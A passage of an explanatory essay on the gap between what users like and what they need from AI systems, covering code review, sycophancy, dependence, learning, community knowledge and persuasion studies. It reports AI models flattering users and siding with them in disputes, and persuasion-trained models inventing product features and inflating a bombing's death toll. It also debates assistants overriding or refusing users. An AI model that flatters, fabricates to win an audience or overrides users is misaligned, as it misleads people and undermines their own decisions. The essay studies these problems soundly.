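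*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on the public code-hosting site GitHub get no review, and that other AI agents dominate the reviews that do happen. The number of reviews is therefore a poor measure of human oversight. Human review of AI-written code may take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of human review. At their company, He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

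### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each developer with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The gains from the tools shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing a product.

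| What the developers produced | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company could therefore report a 180% rise in commits or a 30% rise in releases for the same developers. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't cover software that companies build for their own use.

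Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by bottlenecks. AI speeds up the writing, but people still have to review the code and prepare each release. The paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights on the two, which is an illustrative assumption, the standard formula for a single stage is:

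output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21. Multiplying the code by ten raises output only to 1.26, and adding even more code has almost no further effect.

The same formula supports a more optimistic reading. If better tools or a reorganised workplace later made the human part 50% more productive, output would rise from 1.26 to 1.89, because the extra code would already be there. He and colleagues compare their results to the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which brought gains only after the companies changed how they worked. In their study, developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. Small gains in releases may therefore be an early stage. However, the company studied had unlimited AI budgets and many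 new projects, and He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

The bottleneck could ease because AI writes code that needs less checking or because companies check less, and a rise in merged pull requests would not show which had happened. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. Depth matters because a reviewer can meet a coverage target by approving changes without comment, and at this company the typical reviewer's silent approvals had already roughly doubled.

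## What users need, and how it differs from what they like

A reviewer who approves code without reading it finishes earlier and may like working this way, but still needs to know whether the code is safe. Ratings, return visits and finished tasks do not measure this difference between what users like and what they need.

A need here is something a person must have to avoid a loss that outlasts the conversation, whether in health, money, relationships, understanding, ability or control over their own decisions. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues similarly define well-being as how much an interaction supports a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, not just their mood. Discomfort can contribute to well-being, as when an athlete trains hard.

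### Need and its three rivals

Developers usually rely on something easier to observe than what users need. They can look at what people choose, what they rate highly, or, with more effort, what they would endorse in hindsight if they had the facts. The case of the man with the meal-delivery plan shows how these can differ.

| | How a developer could find out | In his case |
|---|---|---|
| What he chooses | Usage records | The version that keeps offering him slogans |
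| What he rates highly | Thumbs-up, star ratings | Praise for the branding |
| What he would endorse, informed and looking back | Show him the delivery costs, or ask him a year later | Probably a warning, though he may be proud of having tried |
| What he needs | Follow his savings, his relatives' loans and his grasp of costs | To learn that every box loses money before he resigns from his job |

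Philosophers call the third of these "ideal preferences". Manzini, Keeling and colleagues define them in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024) as the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and had time to deliberate clearly and rationally. They write that people's choices are simpler to optimise for, but are only a remote proxy for their deeper goals and aspirations.

A person's informed and considered endorsement is the best single piece of evidence about what they need, but it isn't the same as need, because a product can change the preferences behind it. Manzini and colleagues cite work on recommender systems, which may have an incentive to shift people's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Someone who has gradually replaced his friends with a chatbot may sincerely approve of the result, partly because he now cares less about friends.

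No agreed theory of well-being settles the difficult cases. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* surveys the main candidates. Some theories define well-being as pleasure and the absence of suffering, and others as the fulfilment of desires. Some psychologists name a few basic needs, such as autonomy, competence and relatedness, while others use longer lists, such as PERMA (positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement). The essay concludes that developers can proceed without settling on one theory, because most people agree on many of the ingredients of well-being, including supportive relationships and a sense of growth.

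That is right in the case of the delivery costs, because a man who loses his savings on a plan he would otherwise have dropped is worse off on almost any of these theories. It is less convincing for a lonely person who enjoys an evening of chat. The evening is a benefit if pleasure is what matters, but if relatedness is what matters, it is a benefit only if a chatbot can provide that.

Manzini and colleagues distinguish short-term benefit from flourishing, by which they mean growing into the kind of person one wants to be. An assistant that always agrees can provide plenty of short-term benefit but obstruct flourishing, because its user gets no practice at being wrong or at dealing with someone who wants something else. They worry that if developers consider only immediate preferences, people who want an assistant for self-improvement won't be able to get one, though they don't think everyone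 should want one.

### The paternalism objection

A developer that claims to serve people's needs invites the charge of paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. The argument runs as follows:

1. Adults usually judge what is good for them better than a company can.
2. Developers have their own interests and will interpret "need" in ways that suit them.
3. Experts on well-being disagree with one another and make mistakes.
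4. Developers should therefore give users what they choose or rate highly.

Premise 1 is most plausible when people have the relevant facts, but the assistant is often the source of those facts, as it was in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop. A customer there who was pleased with the wrong television had not decided he could do without the missing feature. Manzini and colleagues borrow three conditions for valid consent from medical ethics: the person must have the capacity to decide, must decide voluntarily and must know enough. An assistant that leaves out the delivery costs fails to meet the last condition. Mentioning them respects the man's judgement, because he can still resign.

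Premise 2 is true, but it also counts against the conclusion, because a company that optimises for ratings or return visits is following its interests too. OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo, for example, set a target for daily users, not for people helped. Suspicion of developers is a good reason to make them disclose what they are optimising for and let outsiders check, but it is no reason to favour profitable metrics.

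The third premise is the strongest. Bai and colleagues' therapy-recommending assistants are a fair example of how concern for users can go wrong. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that their own list of values (benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care) comes from Western philosophy and may not represent other cultures well. A mistaken idea of well-being, built into a product with hundreds of millions of users, would affect far more people than one bad therapist could. An assistant should therefore give reasons for its advice and let people overrule it, but this doesn't mean it should have no view.

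Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on a fourth, false premise, that giving people what they choose is neutral. Training determines what they can choose from, so someone who has only ever received praise can't express a preference for a warning they never saw.

The objection still counts against an assistant that hides options, lectures people who asked a simple question, or refuses to continue because it has decided they have talked enough. It has little force against giving people accurate information they would rather not hear.

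### A mode that people opt into

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues try to meet the objection by giving users a choice. In *Position* they ask developers to offer at least one widely available mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being, and to keep the ordinary default for coding, summaries and similar work. Users would pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant pushed back, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could override it or switch modes. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and recommend auditing those as well.

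An opt-in coach mode answers the charge of paternalism fairly well, but it leaves much of the problem unsolved. It helps people who already suspect they need a coach, while the user who wants to hear that his plan is brilliant will probably choose the concierge. The default still has to be honest for everyone who doesn't opt in, and offering a coach mode doesn't ensure that.

The proposal also needs a way to train on outcomes that arrive weeks later. Its cheapest option is to score each reply for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Somebody would first have to check that those habits really predict better outcomes. The most expensive option is to compare whole conversations by how they turned out. In between, a developer could train a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation and use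 its predictions to reward single replies. In the simplest version of this method, known as reward shaping:

reward for a reply = predicted outcome after it − predicted outcome before it

Suppose the prediction starts at 0.5, drops to 0.3 after a flattering reply and rises to 0.6 after a frank one, and the actual outcome is 0.8. The rewards are −0.2 for the flattery, +0.3 for the frank reply and +0.2 at the end, when the true outcome replaces the last prediction. They add up to 0.3, the actual outcome minus the starting prediction. Since the assistant's replies can't alter the starting prediction, the conversations with the best outcomes still get the highest totals, and training gets a signal at every turn instead of only at the end.

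Anderson and colleagues point out that the arithmetic doesn't define a good outcome, so someone must still decide what counts as one and then measure it. They suggest voluntary follow-up questions, days or weeks later, and established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They accept the criticism that such answers will be noisy and that collecting them could turn into surveillance, but reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives in the long run and which nobody audits.

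### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

The retirement of GPT-4o is a harder test of these distinctions than the meal-delivery plan, because its users had thought about what they wanted. OpenAI first withdrew the model in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers within days after users protested. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o permanently on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Users sent thousands of messages to a live podcast while Sam Altman was a guest, and some tried to rebuild the model at home through OpenAI's programming interface. One wrote that other models only say "I love you", while GPT-4o "made me feel it".

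These people chose GPT-4o and liked it, so it clearly meets the first two measures. The choice was deliberate, since they had to pay for the model and select it, and for six months they preferred it to newer OpenAI models they were familiar with.

It is less clear whether they were informed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that even the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 had been sycophantic, and a person being flattered is badly placed to notice it. The newer models also had safeguards meant to detect health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship that some users had formed. Users were protesting partly because they had lost that relationship, so they and OpenAI disagreed about whether such relationships were harmful at all.

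The clinicians Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed saw both possible benefits and possible harms. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, thought that some socially isolated or neurodivergent users might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot or using it as a kind of journal. She also expected some to grieve as they would for a friend. These are informed opinions about what is likely, not evidence of how these particular users fared before or after February.

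The protest is good evidence that the model mattered to people, but weak evidence about whether it was good for them, because a good friendship and a harmful dependence would both produce strong feelings. Dismissing the protesters as addicts would still be paternalistic.

The claim that OpenAI owed these users something either way is better supported. Manzini and colleagues argue that when people come to depend on an assistant, its developer takes on duties of care, including a duty to limit the harm if it ends the service. Their examples are Replika users, who said their partner had "got a lobotomy" after the company removed some features in early 2023, and a blind user who turns down a public support scheme because an assistant already helps with finding the way. On this view, a developer doesn't have to run an old model forever, but it should find out what people were using it for and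 help them replace it. OpenAI did some of this by giving notice and by using complaints about coldness to add settings for warmth and enthusiasm to the newer models.

An ordinary launch metric would hardly have shown any of this. If each of those users' happiness fell by three points on a ten-point scale and nobody else's changed, the average across all users would fall by 0.003 points.

### Judgement: advice that takes one's side

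Some of the best evidence that people can prefer what serves them worse comes from a study of personal disputes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49% more often than people. This appears to mean percentage points, because the researchers express each model's result as a difference from the human baseline. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the action 39% of the time, which would put the models at about 87%. A relative increase of 49% would put them at only about 58%.

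That rate excludes replies that took no clear side, which left only about 885 of 3,027 replies for a typical model, but the models were also more affirming than people under other ways of counting. In a second test, the models gave one-word verdicts on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and they sided with the writer 51% of the time. Random verdicts would have produced about the same rate, so the result shows that the models departed from the forum's view but not how much of the departure was flattery. In the Würzburg test described earlier, chatbots objected to bad behaviour nine times out of ten. Rates like these evidently depend a great deal on the cases and the form of the answer.

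The experiments on people are more informative. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. All participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right", flattering reply against critical one | Willingness to repair the relationship |
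|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Repair meant apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing one's own behaviour. The effects shrank as the setting became more realistic. In the live chat, flattery lowered willingness to repair from roughly 4.9 to 4.4 out of 7, making people somewhat less conciliatory but not turning them against apologising.

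In their 2025 preprint, which covers the first and third experiments, Cheng and colleagues report that people in both rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% higher. They also trusted the flattering model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A developer who compared the two versions by ratings and intended return visits would have shipped the flattering one, which left people less willing to reconcile. Crowdworkers also mildly preferred agreement in the data that Bai and colleagues collected.

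Participants did not recognise the flattery. Some described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or unbiased, about as often as people who had talked to the critical model described theirs that way. In the second experiment, the flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. Neither the warmth of the reply's tone nor being told that it came from an AI changed how people judged the dispute. The failure to recognise flattery bears directly on the first premise of the paternalism objection, because people who think they are getting an impartial opinion haven't chosen flattery over candour. One likely mechanism is that the flattering replies less often mentioned the other person and how things might look to them.

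The design probably overstates how much harm ordinary flattery does. The researchers instructed the critical version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". No participant talked to a neutral or balanced adviser, so part of each difference may come from criticism that lowered people's confidence. The conflicts in the live chat were deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study also recorded intentions straight after the chat, not whether anyone apologised.

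Cheng and colleagues tested the 11 models between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced the commercial ones, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that when the journal version came out, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy. If current models flatter less, fewer people will encounter sycophancy, but there is no reason to think it would affect those people differently.

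### Dependence: a month with a chatbot

Cheng's participants had a single conversation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 adults who used GPT-4o for 28 days. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being apart from it) and problematic, compulsive use.

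Only some of the results come from random assignment. The findings about time spent using the chatbot are only correlations, because nobody was assigned to use it for longer.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised: neutral voice against text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Randomised: engaging voice against text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Randomised: personal topics against free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
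| Not randomised: more minutes a day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The figures are regression coefficients for questionnaires whose scales run up to 4 or 5, so the effects of voice and topic were very small. The size of the figure in the last row can't be compared with the others. Heavier users also spent less time with other people, but this trial doesn't show whether the chatbot took up that time or whether people who were having a lonely month talked to it more.

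In the randomised results, more engaging design did not consistently go with more dependence. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text, yet it was associated with the lowest emotional dependence. However, Fang and colleagues adjusted these comparisons for time spent, which the voice itself had increased. The adjusted figures therefore estimate how voice and text would compare if people used both equally. A developer deciding whether to launch the voice would also want to know its total effect, including that of the extra minutes. At high levels of use, the advantages of voice faded, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text.

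On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and spent slightly less time with other people. Every group had a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Most participants also used ChatGPT very lightly and began with little dependence on it (1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5), so the trial is a poor guide to people who spend hours a day with a companion app.

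In a companion study of real usage, OpenAI combined an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with user surveys. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, reports that the vast majority of conversations showed no signs of emotional engagement. Even among the heaviest users of voice mode, only a small group had many emotional exchanges, and its members were more likely to agree that they considered ChatGPT a friend. The researchers warn that effects on so few people may disappear in averages across the platform, as they did in Williams and colleagues' simulations. The ChatGPT study relied on imperfect automatic classifiers and users' self-reports.

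Two larger trials found little lasting benefit. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, in trials with 3,532 participants. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. After a month of use, there was no discernible benefit to psychological or social health, though people still showed signs of wanting to continue. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is stronger evidence that people can like a model without benefiting from it than the correlations with time in the MIT trial, but it isn't evidence that the model harmed them.

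*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,302 people in Britain, some of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About three-quarters of those people later said that they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being was no better than that of a control group who had chatted about hobbies. One conversation may be too little to improve someone's well-being, and a general well-being questionnaire may have missed other benefits. A company could easily present the rate at which people follow advice as a sign of success, but in this study that rate did not show that the advice had helped.

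### Skill: practising with help and without

Learning is a good place to compare what users like with what they need, because an exam can measure what a student has learned without asking the student's opinion. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. After a mathematics lesson, the pupils practised with only their notes, with a standard chat interface to GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers. They then sat an exam without AI.

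| | Score in practice, compared with notes alone | Score in the exam, compared with notes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The standard version looked like a success while pupils had it. They used it largely to get answers, and afterwards they did not think they had learned any less. The tutor version removed the harm but brought no measurable gain in the exam, despite a very large gain in practice, and pupils who used it still believed they had done better. A developer therefore could not have worked out from practice scores or pupils' impressions which version taught them more. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a newer model would make fewer mistakes in its explanations. It would also be better at doing the exercise for the pupil, so it isn't clear whether pupils would learn more or less with it.

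An Anthropic trial, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), found a similar loss of learning among adults. The trial gave 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, a task that required an unfamiliar Python library. On a quiz about the library shortly afterwards, those with an AI assistant averaged 50% and those without averaged 67%. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations tended to score higher than people who handed over the work, but they chose their own approach and may have been keener to learn in the first place. The trial was small and tested memory on the same day. It also used a chat assistant, and people using an agent that writes whole programs might learn even less.

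Whether the lost learning matters depends on what the person needs. A programmer who will use the library once may lose nothing by not understanding it, but one who has to review an agent's code next month needs the knowledge the quiz tested. Measuring task completion doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

### Control over one's own beliefs and decisions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, looked for losses of autonomy in real use. They had a language model classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find those that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace their value judgements with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their own values. An example of the last is a user who asks Claude to write an emotional message to a partner and sends it word for word.

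Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had the potential to distort a user's view of reality, one in 2,100 to distort their value judgements, and one in 6,000 to distort their actions. Milder forms were much more common, at about one in 50 to one in 70. Even the rarest category involves many people when an assistant is widely used. However, the classifier rated the potential for distortion from the text of single conversations, which seldom confirmed that anyone came to harm. Newer models have since replaced the ones that produced these conversations.

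Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. These users had often asked for this treatment, for instance by repeatedly requesting a verdict on what to do, so the assistant was giving them something they had both chosen and liked.

Ratings fell below the baseline in conversations where users seemed to have acted on the assistant's judgement or sent its words as their own, and some of these users said they regretted it. Liang and colleagues' hindsight method would predict this. The result suggests that asking users later can correct some of the errors in asking them immediately, but it did not do so for false beliefs. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it continued to rate their conversations favourably, presumably because they still thought it was true.

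## What communities need

The trials described so far measured an assistant's effects one user at a time. A community is a group of people who share something, such as a website, a market or a supply of volunteers' time. A metric can fail a community in two ways. The raters may not represent the community, so that the assistant suits them better than everyone else. Even if they do, the metric can miss a loss when each person gains from an answer but together they use up something they share.

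### Whose preferences the score records

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) reports that only 115 people produced the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. A reward model also pools its raters' choices, so if 90 of 100 raters slightly prefer reply A and the other ten strongly prefer reply B because A misdescribes their religion, A scores higher.

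*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find out how people's preferences among AI replies differ. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, rated the replies and filled in a detailed profile. The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven among those from Africa.

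Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew random samples of US participants, let each sample pick the model it rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited other people. Smaller samples more often picked a worse model. All-male samples tended to pick models that suited the whole population less well than those picked by representative samples of the same size. Samples of 100 white participants did slightly better than representative ones for the population on average, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred them, even though they did worse for participants who weren't white.

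Even the most popular of the four models had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's favourite. The models are now obsolete and the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, so the rankings are only of historical interest. But the problem with averages can recur whenever groups disagree about models.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran a much larger survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests and chose one of four replies to each. Two replies reflected opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's ordinary answer. To someone struggling with a loss, for example, one reply might offer the support of their faith and another might say that healing takes time. The values came from two scales in the World Values Survey, a long-running international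 study. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from physical and economic security ("survival") to self-expression.

People in every country differed widely, with substantial numbers in each corner of the two scales. The 21 language models did not vary as widely, and nearly all their replies in English were secular and favoured self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer. Even so, the disagreement within countries means that if developers made a separate version for each country, it would serve many people there poorly.

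Recruiting more varied raters doesn't solve this on its own, because raters can choose only from the replies they see. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across models. Asking a model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Models trained on these sets learned to follow whichever values the researchers selected, and won roughly 70–90% of comparisons with the original model. Models trained on ordinary sets stayed close to chance. The same language model picked the preferred replies and judged the results, so the test shows that the values became learnable but doesn't show whether people liked the outcome.

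The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how opinion divides on each one as well as which reply won.

### When everyone gains and everyone loses

Better sampling can't reveal a loss that nobody notices in their own conversation. Suppose a community has 1,000 members. Each member can gain 1 unit of benefit from a private answer, but each use takes 0.002 units from every member, perhaps because it leaves one fewer public answer for others to find.

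| Members who use it | Result for each user | Result for each non-user | Total for the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.998 | −0.002 | −1 |
| 500 | 0 | −1 | −500 |
| 1,000 | −1 | – | −1,000 |

Each person gains 0.998 by using the answer, whatever the others do. If everyone uses it, everyone ends at −1, although each would still truthfully say that the answer helped.

This product would pass an A/B test. With 500 people in each group, users end at 0 and non-users at −1, so the measured gain is 1 per person. Both groups bear the shared cost, so it cancels out when the developer subtracts one group's result from the other's. But after the launch, everyone is 1 worse off than if the product had never existed.

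The community loses when the harm from one use, added up over all members, exceeds the user's gain. Here, each use does 0.002 of harm to each of 1,000 members, for a total of 2, against a gain of 1. If the harm to each member were only 0.0005, universal use would leave everyone 0.5 better off.

### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, is the closest real case. An answer posted there also helps people who later search for the same problem, while a chatbot's answer normally helps only the person who asked. Chatbots also gained much of their programming ability from training on such sites.

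Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compares this with activity on two mathematics sites and on Stack Overflow's Russian and Chinese counterparts, where ChatGPT was less likely to have had an effect, and attributes a 15.6% fall in posting to ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues later put the six-month decline at 25%, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026).

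The decline continued. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed more than two million questions about 30 programming languages in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*. By November 2025, the number of new questions was about 80% below the level projected from the pre-ChatGPT trend. This estimate extends that trend for three years without comparison sites, so it includes the effects of anything else that drove people away.

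Easy questions on well-covered topics disappeared fastest. In a sample of questions about Python, the share that a model classed as basic fell from about 33% to 7%, while the advanced share rose from 15% to 54%. Han, Kim and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but the total number of questions was falling. If Python questions also fell by 80%, every 100 became 20, and about 11 of those were advanced, compared with 15 before. Advanced questions may therefore have become rarer too, but more slowly than basic ones.

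It is less clear how much the community has lost. Many basic questions repeat ones already answered, and the 2023 study found no significant change in how people voted on posts, which suggests that their quality did not fall. But easy questions have traditionally helped beginners start taking part, and new tools will need public answers that don't exist yet. No one has measured this shared loss, so it is unknown whether Stack Overflow resembles the version of the example in which everyone loses or the one in which everyone gains.

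Wikipedia has clearly lost readers, but the evidence that it has lost contributors is weak. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studied Google's AI Overviews, which place a generated answer above the search results. Google introduced them to all US users in May 2024, well before users in Germany or France. English articles lost 5.45% of their visits from search engines compared with the same articles in German, and 4.82% compared with those in French, or about 100 million visits a month. The effect on American readers is probably larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. According to Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% in a year, and blamed generative AI and search summaries.

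The foundation fears that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donors, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports. Studies of editing have not confirmed this so far:

- *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) covers twelve language editions and found no effect on the number of edits or editors.
- *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost views relative to others. They may also have received fewer edits, but that result was inconclusive.
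- Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, looked at the pages where English Wikipedia's editors discuss articles and set policy. Edits to the policy pages fell by more than a fifth relative to article edits when ChatGPT appeared, but the long-term trend did not change. Because article edits were the baseline, the method would miss a decline that affected both.

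Editors may respond more slowly than readers. An AI product can also send people to a community. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which commenting rose in Reddit communities that AI Overviews had begun to draw on, possibly because the summaries often link to Reddit. How much a community loses therefore depends partly on whether the product is designed to send people to the sources of its answers.

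### Reports sent to volunteer maintainers

In the worked example everyone shares the burden equally, but when people use AI to write bug reports for open-source software, a handful of maintainers, often volunteers, bear nearly all of it. Someone can generate a convincing report of a security flaw in a minute and may win a cash reward. The maintainers can then spend hours checking whether the flaw exists.

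Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports looked like worthless AI output. Only about 5% of all the reports described a real vulnerability. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Companies that use coding agents have a similar bottleneck in code review, but they pay their reviewers and can hire more.

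AI-assisted bug reports can help maintainers when the faults are real. In autumn 2025, a security researcher used AI tools to find faults in curl and sent its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, a list that led to dozens of fixes. An AI developer who counts each finished report as a completed task can't distinguish that list from worthless reports, because people outside the product do the checking.

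### Training models to win an audience

Sellers, politicians and people seeking attention online also use language models, and their success can harm everyone who relies on honest information. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when training rewards models for winning over an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, who compared two messages and chose one. Training then made the models more likely to write the kind of message that won. In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

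Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives results for the version with comments. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of contests against its untrained version.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Problem measured | Share of messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | Misrepresents the product | 2.3% → 2.6% |
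| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | Misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |

Despite instructions to stay truthful, one trained model invented a silicone case for a watch, and another raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. Populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased.

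The paper's headline figures make the effect look larger and more consistent than it is. Its "188.6% more disinformation" is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing from a different training run. In the run where sales rose 6.3%, deceptive marketing rose 5.7%. The Llama model's social media posts became more accurate, so winning an audience does not always require more falsehoods.

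El and Zou tested whether the gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people in one case, and it did. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The experiment had no rival firms responding to one another over time, so the "race to the bottom" that El and Zou warn of is an inference. It is plausible, because a seller whose competitor gains six points by exaggerating has a reason to do the same. The harm falls on buyers, voters and honest competitors, and the seller's figures don't measure it.

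### Whether an assistant should weigh people other than its user

Developers could train assistants to take account of these other people. Most assistants already refuse some requests that would harm others. The research organisation Forethought proposes in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* that assistants should also sometimes act for the benefit of others without being asked, even if this makes them slightly less helpful. Its examples include pointing out a safety flaw in a government contractor's design and mentioning the risk of flooding to a city planner. Its main argument is that if AI systems come to do much of the work of companies and governments, small habits of this kind could add up to a large effect on society.

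The case for simply doing what the user asks rests on several objections, most of which Forethought discusses:

- A company could present its own values, or its commercial interests, as the public good. Forethought's answer is to limit the behaviour to uncontroversial matters, which excludes subjects such as abortion, and to publish what the assistant is trained to do.
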